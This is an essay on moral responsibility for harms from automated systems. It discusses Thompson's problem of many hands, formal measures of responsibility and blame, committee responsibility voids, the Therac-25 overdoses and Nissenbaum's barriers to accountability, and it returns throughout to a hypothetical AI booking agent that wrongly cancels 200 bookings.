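*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* also describes a forward-looking version of the problem, which arises when people need to act together and it isn't clear who should do what. Before that Thursday, someone needed to check that the booking agent could handle bank transfers. The finance department could have mentioned the new payment method, the integrator could have asked about it, and the operations manager could have arranged a test, but nobody had given any of them the job. A forward-looking gap in responsibility can easily lead to a backward-looking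 one, because it is hard to blame a person for neglecting a task they were never assigned.

### Three excuses

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that we could hold individuals responsible much more often than people suppose if we accepted familiar excuses less readily.

One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The operations manager might say that his staff hated the approval screen and that his deputy would have switched it off a week later. This may well be true, since organisations are designed so that one person can replace another. But the excuse works only by passing the responsibility to the deputy, who could have said the same about the next person in line, and so on. If we accept it from the manager, we have to accept it from all of them, and then nobody is responsible for switching off the screen, even though somebody did it.

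The excuse is tempting because the usual test of causation has a weakness. Under this "but-for" test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose two clerks independently cancel the same booking at the same moment. If either clerk had not acted, the other would still have cancelled it, so the test implies that neither caused the cancellation.

Thompson uses a revised test from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act sufficient for the outcome been present. Without the second clerk's order, the first clerk's would have been necessary, and vice versa, so both clerks are causes. The manager is also a cause, because his act would have been necessary if no replacement had been waiting to switch off the screen.

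This repair still struggles when no single act is enough. Suppose Anna, Ben and a third person pushed a parked car into a lake when any two of them could have managed it. No single push was necessary or sufficient. Lawyers and philosophers deal with such cases by looking for a set of acts that was sufficient and asking whether it would still be sufficient with one act removed. Anna and Ben's pushes were enough together, but Ben's was not enough alone, so Anna's push was a cause. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts this test to groups of interacting machines.

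Being a cause of a harm is only a minimum condition for responsibility, and a harm may have dozens of causes. Thompson thinks we often identify the important ones by asking who failed to do what we had a right to expect of them. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, he can still be one of its most important causes.

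It also helps to describe the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to find anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but easier to find out who skipped the usual safety precautions. Likewise, several parties contributed to the loss of 200 bookings, but only the manager let the agent cancel bookings without approval. This is useful as long as investigators remember that they have changed the question, because the customers are still complaining about losing their rooms.

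Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson accepts it only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The manager did not know that customers had started paying by bank transfer. Thompson would still reject his excuse if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if he did not foresee this particular one. Most people who have worked in an office know that departments change their procedures without telling each other. The employee has a much stronger case, because the same instruction had been harmless a month earlier and she thought that somebody would have to approve any cancellation.

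Officials also say that they had no choice. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The captain still makes a choice, even though he did not choose the options. Assessing this excuse means establishing which alternatives were realistically available. For example, American regulators may have had to allow drilling in deep water, but they had the authority to make oil companies spend more on safety. The manager was under pressure from staff who found the approval screen slow, but he could have kept it for any batch of more than ten cancellations.

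By this reasoning, the manager deserves much of the blame and the employee fairly little. But Thompson admits that even after we reject every bad excuse, the harm in a large disaster can be greater than all the individual faults put together.

That is true, but it seems to have little to do with the number of people involved. A driver who glances at his phone for two seconds may kill a child, and that harm is far out of proportion to his fault, even though he acted alone. If such cases leave some harm for which nobody is fully to blame, the reason is bad luck, which can simply cause more harm in a larger organisation.

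### Degrees of responsibility

If responsibility comes in degrees, it would be convenient to measure them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a formula based on how close an act came to being decisive. If the act was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. An act that was not a cause has degree 0.

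Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter changed her mind, the candidate would still win. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and her vote would have decided it. So k is 5, and her degree of responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If the actual result was 6–5, no other votes need to change for a majority voter's vote to be decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six people in the majority has a degree of 1. The five who voted against the winner have a degree of 0. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

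The eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to almost 2, and those of the six-person majority add up to 6. Because the degrees need not add up to 1, they do not behave like probabilities, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also notes, and a court could not use them as shares to divide a bill.

The formula fits the intuition that a vote matters less in a landslide. It treats "someone else would have done it" as a partial excuse rather than a complete one. This seems reasonable for elections but much less so for crimes. If ten people shoot a man at the same moment and any one of the bullets would have killed him, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Few people would conclude that each is a tenth as guilty as a lone murderer, or that a murderer can reduce his guilt by recruiting accomplices.

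Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so it does not measure moral responsibility. They say that to judge Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs, we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

They do offer a separate measure of blame that accounts for what people knew. Imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle has a live bullet, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each of them thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his own shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In general, the degree of blame is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected to have, given their beliefs before acting.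 The measure can also use the beliefs a person ought to have had instead of their actual ones, as a lawyer might when judging a doctor who never read about a drug's side effects.

Both measures can be applied to the cancelled bookings. Suppose the bookings would have survived if the employee had not typed her instruction, if the approval screen had been on, or if the finance department had not accepted bank transfers. Each of these three factors was then decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. This result describes the causes accurately but doesn't help decide whom to blame.

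The measure of blame gives a better result. The employee believed that the screen was on and expected to lose only drafts, so her degree of blame is close to 0. If the manager should have seen a one-in-five chance that the agent would some day wrongly cancel a large batch of bookings, his degree of blame is 0.2. The order seems right, although 0.2 sounds low for the person most at fault. Under the same measure, a drunk driver who has a 1% chance of killing somebody, and does, has a degree of blame of only 0.01.

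Mu and Najib use a different method, which does assign shares of responsibility. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and they crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars collide only if neither stops.

If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. Mu and Najib work out how much each car's failure to brake adds to the risk, and average this over the two orders in which one could count the failures. This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing up a joint result:

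- For the first car, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.6 if its failure is counted first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it is counted second. The average of 0.48 and 0.8 is 0.64.
- For the second car, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.2, or from 0.6 to 1. The average of 0.08 and 0.4 is 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars could not have avoided, so neither car is responsible for it. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. But if two human drivers had made the same choice in those cars, it would be odd to call one nearly three times as reckless as the other. The shares measure how much each car could have reduced the risk by braking, and Mu and Najib don't claim that the shares settle moral responsibility.

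### A decision that most of the committee opposed

A vote can also produce a result that most of the voters think is wrong. Suppose that a committee of three, and not the operations manager, had decided what to do about the approval screen. Company policy allows the screen to be switched off only if the agent is accurate *and* its mistakes can be reversed in time. The members disagree:

| | Is the agent accurate? | Are mistakes reversible? | Switch off the screen? |
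|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The screen stays on if the committee votes on it directly, but goes off if the committee votes on the two questions and then applies the policy, because the answer to each question is yes. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* (Duijf 2018) describes a version in which a three-member university committee must decide whether an academic is excellent at research, teaching and service. Each member thinks the academic is weak in a different area, so he passes each criterion by two votes to one and gets tenure, although all three members oppose it.

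Suppose the travel company's committee votes on the two questions, and the agent then cancels the 200 bookings. Tom and Lena can say they opposed switching off the screen, and Nadia can say she had only one vote. Some philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, conclude from cases like this that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this conclusion is too quick.

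Chockler and Halpern's formula supports them, at least on causation. Each question passed by a single vote, so the screen would have stayed on if Tom had changed his answer on accuracy, Lena had changed hers on reversibility, or Nadia had changed either of hers. All three members therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test that gives the opposite result. They count someone as responsible only if, at some point, that person could have *guaranteed* a different outcome whatever the others did. No committee member could do that, since the other two could always outvote them. The results differ because only the weaker test takes the other members' actual votes as given.

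Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see what has already happened, a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the process unfolds, there is a point at which one person could have secured either outcome alone. For example, a dean who could decide a matter herself may pass it to a committee to avoid being unpopular. She remains responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled it either way. Likewise, if the decision had been the operations manager's to make, he couldn't have escaped responsibility by setting up a committee.

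*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a related result, that only an elected dictatorship can prevent responsibility from being spread among several people. But we often set up committees so that no one person can decide. At an American Minuteman missile site, two officers must turn their keys at the same time to launch, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. If they launch on the President's order, the President and both officers are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch.

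But if the President gives the order and one officer refuses to turn his key, Naumov and Tao's definition implies that nobody is responsible for the missile staying in its silo. Neither officer could have guaranteed a launch, because the other might have refused. This is strange if the other officer did turn his key, because most people would say the officer who refused stopped the launch. Some of the gaps Naumov and Tao find may therefore come from their demanding definition.

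Duijf looks at how the members reasoned. If they were reasonably pursuing their own interests, there was no real group to hold responsible, and so no void between the group's responsibility and theirs. If they should have been cooperating, those who didn't are to blame. Duijf concludes that voids can arise only among people who are working together.

Even then, a bad result usually means that somebody was wrong about the facts. The agent was not accurate enough, because it misread "pending", and its mistakes could not be reversed in time, because the hotels had resold 60 of the rooms. Tom was wrong about accuracy, Lena about reversibility, and Nadia about both. Tom and Lena opposed the final decision, but that doesn't excuse them, because each helped pass one of the claims it was based on.

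Braham and van Hees would call this fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. The term also seems to fit the original case, where the manager is responsible for the missing check and the finance department for the change it did not disclose. According to Naumov and Tao, Braham and van Hees proved that a committee voting in this way can avoid both voids and fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship.

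A true void is still possible if everyone had good reasons for their mistakes. Tom might have read a year of logs without finding one wrong cancellation. Lena might have relied on a contract that gave the company 24 hours to reinstate a booking, and the hotels then broke that contract. If Nadia had relied on the same evidence, it would be unfair to blame any of them.

Duijf suggests that experts' judgements are generally justified and laypeople's are not, so a committee of experts can leave a void but a committee of laypeople cannot. This is too simple, because an expert may vote without reading the file and a layperson may take good advice. Duijf also says that one has to check whether people's beliefs were justified in each case, which seems a better rule.

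In one kind of void, nobody is wrong about the outside world. For example, Clarice has the ball in a football match, and Devin can run left or right to receive her pass. Both directions are equally good, and they have no time to talk. She passes left, he runs right, and their team loses. Each has an equally good case for blaming the other for going the wrong way.

The integrator and the travel company were in a slightly similar position if each expected the other to raise any change in payment methods, but they had two weeks to email about it. Two organisations that could have talked can rarely use the footballers' excuse, so voids of this kind should be uncommon in business. Where they do occur, agreeing beforehand who does what would remove them.

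### Naming someone in advance

Thompson's own remedy is roughly this kind of agreement. In his introduction to *Restoring Responsibility*, he argued that officials answer for the conditions in which they make decisions as well as for the decisions themselves. He later turned this into a proposal he calls prospective design responsibility.

After a failure, investigators find out who did what, to separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation. The organisation then names particular people who must watch for such defects and repair them, or recommend repairs. If they neglect this, they can be blamed for the next disaster, even if many hands cause it.

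Thompson focuses on the future because a search for the people who designed a faulty organisation usually runs into the problem of many hands again. They may have built it up over decades, and some will have left. The people who knew about a defect were often not the ones with the power to fix it.

The travel company could appoint someone to review the booking agent's permissions whenever a payment method, a tool or an office routine changes. The finance department would have to tell her about bank transfers, and she would have to find out what the agent did with them. If she neglected to, she would be responsible for the failure, even though she had never typed an instruction or switched anything off.

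Such an overseer has to be independent and knowledgeable. Thompson derives these requirements from the excuses of compulsion and ignorance, since an independent overseer can't easily claim she was pressured and a knowledgeable one can't claim she didn't know. The requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation have usually worked in it for years and have friends there.

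Thompson illustrates the proposal with three official investigations. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Its report therefore contains sentences such as "Information was not shared", from which a reformer cannot tell whose job needs to change. In Thompson's view, investigators need to know who made which decision and what else that person could have done, though he does not insist that they publish names or punish anyone.

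Thompson thinks the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill did better because its members were more independent of party politics and knew the subject. It found a series of identifiable mistakes by three companies, and poor oversight by a government agency that had to both promote drilling and police it. The government later split up the agency. Thompson describes these cases as illustrative sketches, and they are better evidence that vague responsibility does damage than that named overseers prevent it.

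One objection to appointing overseers is that it adds more hands. Thompson admits the irony, but replies that overseers differ from the people they oversee because they have no task except oversight and no interest that conflicts with it. If several overseers have equal rank, rules can establish which of them takes priority when they disagree. Putting overseers above other overseers is riskier because they may duplicate each other's work, and it raises the question of who oversees the people at the top.

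He thinks an upper layer can avoid this if its task is narrow enough. His example comes from the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings risked losing its customers. The US Senate adopted a plan for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new bond issue of this kind, though Congress dropped it from the final law. The board would only have stopped banks from shopping around for a rating they liked, and would not have rated anything itself.

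This answers the objection as long as the new jobs are distinct. Before the oil spill, several agencies shared oversight of drilling, and none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster. The people who hold these jobs also need the power to do them. The September 11 commission proposed a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the intelligence agencies, but the director never received the power over budgets and staff that the job required. If the travel company's overseer could read the agent's logs but had no authority to switch the approval screen back on, she would be in the same position, unable to help the customers who complained to her.

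## Why computerised societies lose track of who answers

An overseer like the one Thompson proposes can only repair a defect once somebody accepts that the defect exists. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients, while its manufacturer repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. In 1996 the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum used the case to explain why computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. Her concern, as described by Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, was that too often nobody would step forward, sometimes because people wanted to evade blame and sometimes because everyone was genuinely puzzled.

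### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the high-current beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose.

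An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner used lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct what followed.

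*Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) names the first patient as Katie Yarborough, a 61-year-old manicurist. In June 1985, during treatment in Marietta, Georgia, she felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a normal dose of about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and engineers called back three days later to say it couldn't. Yarborough lost a breast and the use of an arm.

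Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as operators normally did, and kept pressing it until the machine shut down completely. The patient had received roughly 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that indicated the turntable's position. It modified the design and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

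That figure helped conceal the next accident. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff ruled out chemotherapy, then X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that after such an improvement in safety, they hadn't believed the machine could be at fault.

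In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed P to continue the treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without finding the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him they knew of no other overdoses. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake while treating another man. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and he and the first patient both died of their injuries.

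Hager and the operator then repeated what she had done until they could produce the error at will. They found that it depended on how fast she worked. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished her correction in that time, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

The sixth accident, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different mistake in the program. The software checked the turntable only when a certain number was not zero. The program added one to this number on each pass, but it could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient, who was supposed to receive 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died three months later.

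### Why no single fault settles the blame

One person wrote the Therac-25's program over several years, partly by reusing code from older machines, and left AECL in 1986. When lawyers in one of the lawsuits asked about the programmer's education and experience, none of the AECL employees they questioned could tell them anything.

AECL's own 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It nonetheless put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Later, the company had no proper procedure for following up reports of accidents.

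The hospitals contributed too. Tyler treated a patient without a working camera or intercom, and Marietta had disabled the printout that would have recorded the treatment. But operators had good reason to think that error messages were harmless. At one clinic, the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's manual didn't explain the codes, and the Tyler operator said her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

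American regulators had let AECL sell the machine under a notification procedure for products similar to ones already on the market. Manufacturers had to report accidents, but hospitals didn't, and a government study later found that the regulator heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Canadian regulators did better at first, asking AECL in November 1985 for an independent lock on the turntable and for any dose fault to stop the treatment altogether. AECL installed no lock and only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. Nobody had forced it to comply by the time of the Tyler accidents.

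The overdoses resulted from the programmer's mistakes combined with AECL's decision to leave out protective circuits, and neither would have hurt anyone without the other. The Therac-20, which had those circuits, contained the same mistake that caused the Tyler accidents, but it never hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on a Therac-20. The physicist there worked out that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, and that the circuits were keeping the beam off.

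Leveson and Turner conclude that naming a single cause for such an accident is usually a serious mistake. They also find "human error" unhelpful as an explanation because it covers almost everything, including a designer's failure to allow for a part wearing out. Computing Cases' *Therac-25* treats safety as a property of the machine, the people and their surroundings together, since an unplugged camera can matter as much as a line of code.

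Even so, not everyone was equally to blame. The operator at Tyler acted on a display that showed too small a dose. AECL had already heard about burned patients at other hospitals when, by Hager's account, it told him there were none. It was also the only party that could have put all the reports together. Leveson and Turner say they didn't set out to criticise the manufacturer, but their evidence implicates AECL much more than anyone else.

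### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum used Feinberg's analysis, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. She identified four barriers to accountability, each of which makes it harder to find such a person.

The first is the problem of many hands, which she found at four levels. In a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a product. Different teams write different modules, often with code from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs, as the booking agent depended on the payment tool. When software controls a machine, the fault may lie in the hardware or in its connection to the software.

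The problem of many hands can arise even when only one person writes the program, as the Therac-25 shows. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the program contained routines from the Therac-20, which AECL had developed with a French company. At Hamilton, AECL blamed a switch for what was probably a software error. Leveson and Turner point out that engineers can always attribute a software error to a temporary hardware failure unless such a machine keeps a detailed record of what happened inside it.

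The problem of many hands also splits Feinberg's two conditions, being at fault and causing the harm, between different people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the programmer or designer is usually the one at fault, but the user's action leads directly to the harm. An investigator may therefore find no single person who meets both conditions.

The second barrier is the "bug", Nissenbaum's term for errors in modelling, design and coding. Programmers often describe bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", and people don't blame anyone for a natural hazard. But because large programs nearly always contain errors, their makers have more reason to guard against them. AECL, for example, could have kept the hardware locks even though it could not have been sure of finding the counter that rolled over to zero.

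*Opening the sources of accountability*, a reply to Nissenbaum, distinguishes bugs in which a program fails to do what its designers clearly intended from bugs that appear when the world differs from what they had imagined. For example, an American missile warning system once mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack because nobody had thought about the moon. The paper argues that we should hold designers less accountable for this second kind of bug. By that standard, the Therac-25's programmer has a poor excuse for the number that went back to zero. The booking agent's integrator, who had tested only card payments, has a better excuse, though bank transfers are much easier to foresee than radar reflections from the moon.

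The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people find one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that others played. Blaming the computer is tempting because it is often the most immediate cause and now does work that a person used to be responsible for. She compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death, but it has no intentions, and finding it would not end a murder inquiry.

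Most of the students Friedman and Millett interviewed didn't seriously hold computers morally responsible, but the barrier can work without that belief. According to the subheading of Rose's article, "a series of simple computer errors" sabotaged the machine. The phrase doesn't imply that the computer was morally at fault, but it leaves out AECL, and a reader who accepts it as a full explanation has no reason to ask about the missing locks.

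The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, is more about power than confusion. Nissenbaum noted that consumer software licences usually had one section setting out the producer's rights and another denying its accountability. AECL also claimed proprietary rights over its program. It refused when hospitals asked to see the code. When they asked for an independent evaluation, its representative said this might not be possible. He told them two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he couldn't name them.

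### Remedies and objections

Nissenbaum recommended a standard of care for software, with explicit guidelines for producing safer and more reliable systems. This would weaken the excuse that bugs are inevitable, because an investigator could check whether the developers had done what competent developers do. Leveson and Turner list practices that such a standard could include: documenting the program while writing it, testing its parts separately as well as together, and designing the software to record errors. AECL seems to have done little of this. It told American regulators that it had no single test plan, since it had tested the hardware and software "over many years".

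Leveson and Turner also see a danger in standards, because a company that has met them may feel it has done its duty and stop looking for problems. A standard can also end up requiring outdated techniques.

Nissenbaum next recommended keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate. She wanted investigators to examine everyone who contributed, and to presume that someone is accountable unless careful study shows that the malfunction was "no one's fault". In one of the Therac-25 lawsuits, lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. The settlement may have been fair to the patient or the family, but it meant that the programmer never had to explain the program.

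She also wanted strict liability for software, so that a producer would have to pay for harm even when many hands had contributed to it. Cooper and colleagues still support this for a range of harms. They argue that it shifts the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best able to prevent the harm, who then have a reason to take extraordinary care.

These two recommendations partly conflict. If a victim doesn't need to prove fault, her lawyers have less reason to find out who was at fault, and the company can pay without explaining itself. Strict liability therefore needs to be combined with another measure, such as a regulator with the power to demand an explanation.

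Objections to Nissenbaum's essay began in the same issue of the journal with Szolovits's (1996) comment, *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems*. *Opening the sources of accountability* accepts her standard of care but rejects strict liability, because it would discourage people from writing software for dangerous but valuable purposes. It points out that we will never know how many lives computer-controlled radiation machines saved while they were still unsafe. Commentators have made similar arguments about AI. *How should AI liability work* credits software with driving American growth for at least two decades and warns that lawsuits could bring this "to a dramatic halt".

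The worry is reasonable for some software, but the Therac-25 is a bad example. The locks were an established technology that the older machines had. If AECL had expected to pay for every overdose, it would probably have kept them, and patients would still have had the benefits of a more compact machine.

The same article proposes open-source software, which anyone may read and change, as an alternative. Having many people involved then becomes an advantage, because a stranger can spot an error that the author missed, and programmers take care because their reputations depend on it. A public record of changes also shows who wrote what. Open code might have helped the hospitals that wanted to see AECL's program, but reading code has limits. AECL later hired an outside consultant to inspect parts of the program. The consultant found no faulty path in the functions that controlled the beam's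 scanning and energy, but couldn't be confident that they were reliable, because the code was too complex and time was short. Open source also does nothing to compensate a victim. The article acknowledges that its proposal avoids the fourth barrier by giving up ownership rather than by accepting liability.

### How machine learning changed the barriers

Nissenbaum was writing about programs in which people had written every rule. In 2022 she and her co-authors reconsidered the barriers for machine learning, in which a model learns its behaviour from data.

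Different people may be in charge of each stage of developing such a model. Suppose a company wants software that detects skin cancer in photographs. Somebody first turns this aim into a precise task and collects labelled photographs. Others choose a type of model, perhaps one that another company designed. Developers then train many versions and select the best by some measure, such as average accuracy. Another group deploys the model and monitors it. If it later misses cancers on dark skin, the cause may be the photographs, the choice of measure, or a failure to monitor the results. A small bias at the first stage can also grow at the next.

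Programmers in 1996 already borrowed pieces of code, but a developer can now take a whole general-purpose model trained by a large company and adapt it to a narrow use. If the result is harmful, the company can say that it never intended that use, and the developer can say that nobody explained the model's limits. The borrowed model is itself the product of many hands, so the problem repeats inside each component. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms. They suggest audits at every stage, because auditing only the finished system may reveal an error without showing its source.

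Statistical error gives developers a better excuse than bugs do. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate, both in testing and in use. If it examines 10,000 patients, about 600 will get a wrong result. When one of them complains, the developer can reply that the system is working as promised.

The reply is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Someone decided that 94% was good enough, and someone decided whether a doctor would check the results. An average can also hide negligence. If 400 of the 600 errors came from a single clinic with an old camera, the system would still meet its target, but whoever was monitoring it should have noticed. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer can switch excuses, first calling a wrong diagnosis a bug and then, if the patient rejects that, saying the model's overall error rate is within specification.

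Developers might also blame a bad result on chance. Training usually involves shuffling the examples, and in one experiment that Cooper and colleagues cite, changing the order made a surprising difference to how well a model detected tumours. But developers could have trained the model several times and compared the results.

Cooper and colleagues also object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it implies that the algorithm is accountable, when its developers, owners and operators should be. The phrase also draws attention away from everything around the algorithm. For example, researchers who study whether a program gives judges fair advice about bail may overlook unfairness in the rest of the court system. Some people who use the phrase surely mean only that companies should answer for their algorithms, and in their case the objection is mostly about wording. It applies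 more strongly to a company that publishes a technical test of its model as its whole account.

Researchers do not always treat errors as inevitable. Many tried to correct unfair discrimination when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable result of biased data, and they came to expect the same of others. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that a profession can lower the barriers to accountability by changing which errors it excuses.

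### Supply chains

Many AI systems involve several organisations that have never dealt with each other directly. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe systems that depend on a chain of separate companies that pass data to one another. Each company can see only so far along the chain, a limit the three researchers call the "accountability horizon".

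In the booking case, the payment provider, the developer and the customers could each see only a small part of the chain. If the customers complain to the travel company, its manager can explain why he switched off the approval screen, but not why the model read "pending" as "unpaid". He may have no right to demand an explanation from the developer, because his contract is with the integrator.

Finding out who did what in a supply chain is a different problem from finding out who did what inside AECL. A court or regulator could, at least in principle, question all of AECL's employees because they worked for one company. In a supply chain, somebody has to arrange in advance for each company to keep records and share them with the next. Otherwise, investigators can't trace what happened beyond the companies whose contracts require them to share records.

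### Crumple zones and sinks

When responsibility can't be traced along the chain, blame often falls on the person nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that they absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Design & Reuse's *Who's at fault when code kills?* describes how a court sentenced physicists to four years in prison after patients had died. The physicists said that the software should at least have warned them about confusing data. Its manufacturer, Multidata, had by then escaped every lawsuit brought by patients and relatives. The column calls this a miscarriage of justice because the physicists had broken no rule in the manual. They may still have been at fault, since experts may have duties that no manual mentions, but it is hard to see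 why any fault of theirs should have excused the manufacturer.

American law has sometimes encouraged this pattern. In 2009, Penn Medicine reported Ross Koppel and David Kreda's complaint that sellers of health software were virtually "liability-free". The sellers relied on the doctrine of the "learned intermediary", which presumes that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can spot and correct the software's mistakes. Clinicians could therefore be liable even if they had followed the seller's instructions exactly.

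The presumption is fair when the clinician can spot the mistake. A pharmacist who sees a tenfold dose on the screen should question it. But the operator at Tyler could not have detected the overdose from the display, which indicated that too little radiation had been delivered. Before blaming the nearest human, an investigator should ask what that person could see and whether they had the time and authority to intervene.

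AIhub adds that people in this position not only take the blame but also correct the system's mistakes every day, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the travel company's staff had been rejecting a few bad cancellations each week while the approval screen was on, customers would have had no complaints, and the operations manager might therefore have concluded that the agent no longer needed the screen.

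Blame can also disappear. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British writer Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that break the link between the people a decision affects and anyone who could change it. A customer who lost her room might ring the travel company and reach an assistant who can only read out the cancellation policy. The assistant didn't make the decision and can't reverse it, and whoever wrote the policy never hears the call. She could blame the assistant, which would make him a crumple zone, but if she sees that he isn't at fault, she has nobody to complain to.

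In its reply to the Yakima hospital, AECL gave two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have burned the patient. It ended by saying that it had informed its Hazards Committee, "as is normal practice", but the hospital had no way to question the committee.

Rules and software can serve honest purposes and still act as accountability sinks. A policy that treats all customers alike, for instance, protects them from favouritism. The remedy is to give someone the power to make exceptions and to ensure that complaints reach the people who write the policy.

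### The barriers by 2026

Some barriers are lower than when Nissenbaum described them. Since 1990, American law has required hospitals to report serious accidents with medical devices. Such reports would have helped to connect the burns in Georgia with those in Washington. Ownership without liability has also weakened a little. The American Council on Science and Health describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which patients' lawyers argued that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court held that this was a viable claim against the software's maker, but did not find the maker liable. In the European Union, new rules that treat software as a product for liability purposes are due to apply from 9 December 2026.

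There has been less progress on a standard of care. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) found that American courts had almost universally refused to recognise malpractice by software developers, although they recognise it by doctors. *How should AI liability work* says it is still hard to tell what a careful developer would do. The lack of a standard matters most for bugs and statistical errors, because without one a victim can't easily show that an error was avoidable.

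The problem of many hands has worsened because companies build on one another's models. Cooper and colleagues also warn of a newer scapegoat, the human user. A manufacturer can blame a driver for misusing its self-driving feature, even if the feature's name or instructions encouraged the driver to trust it too much.

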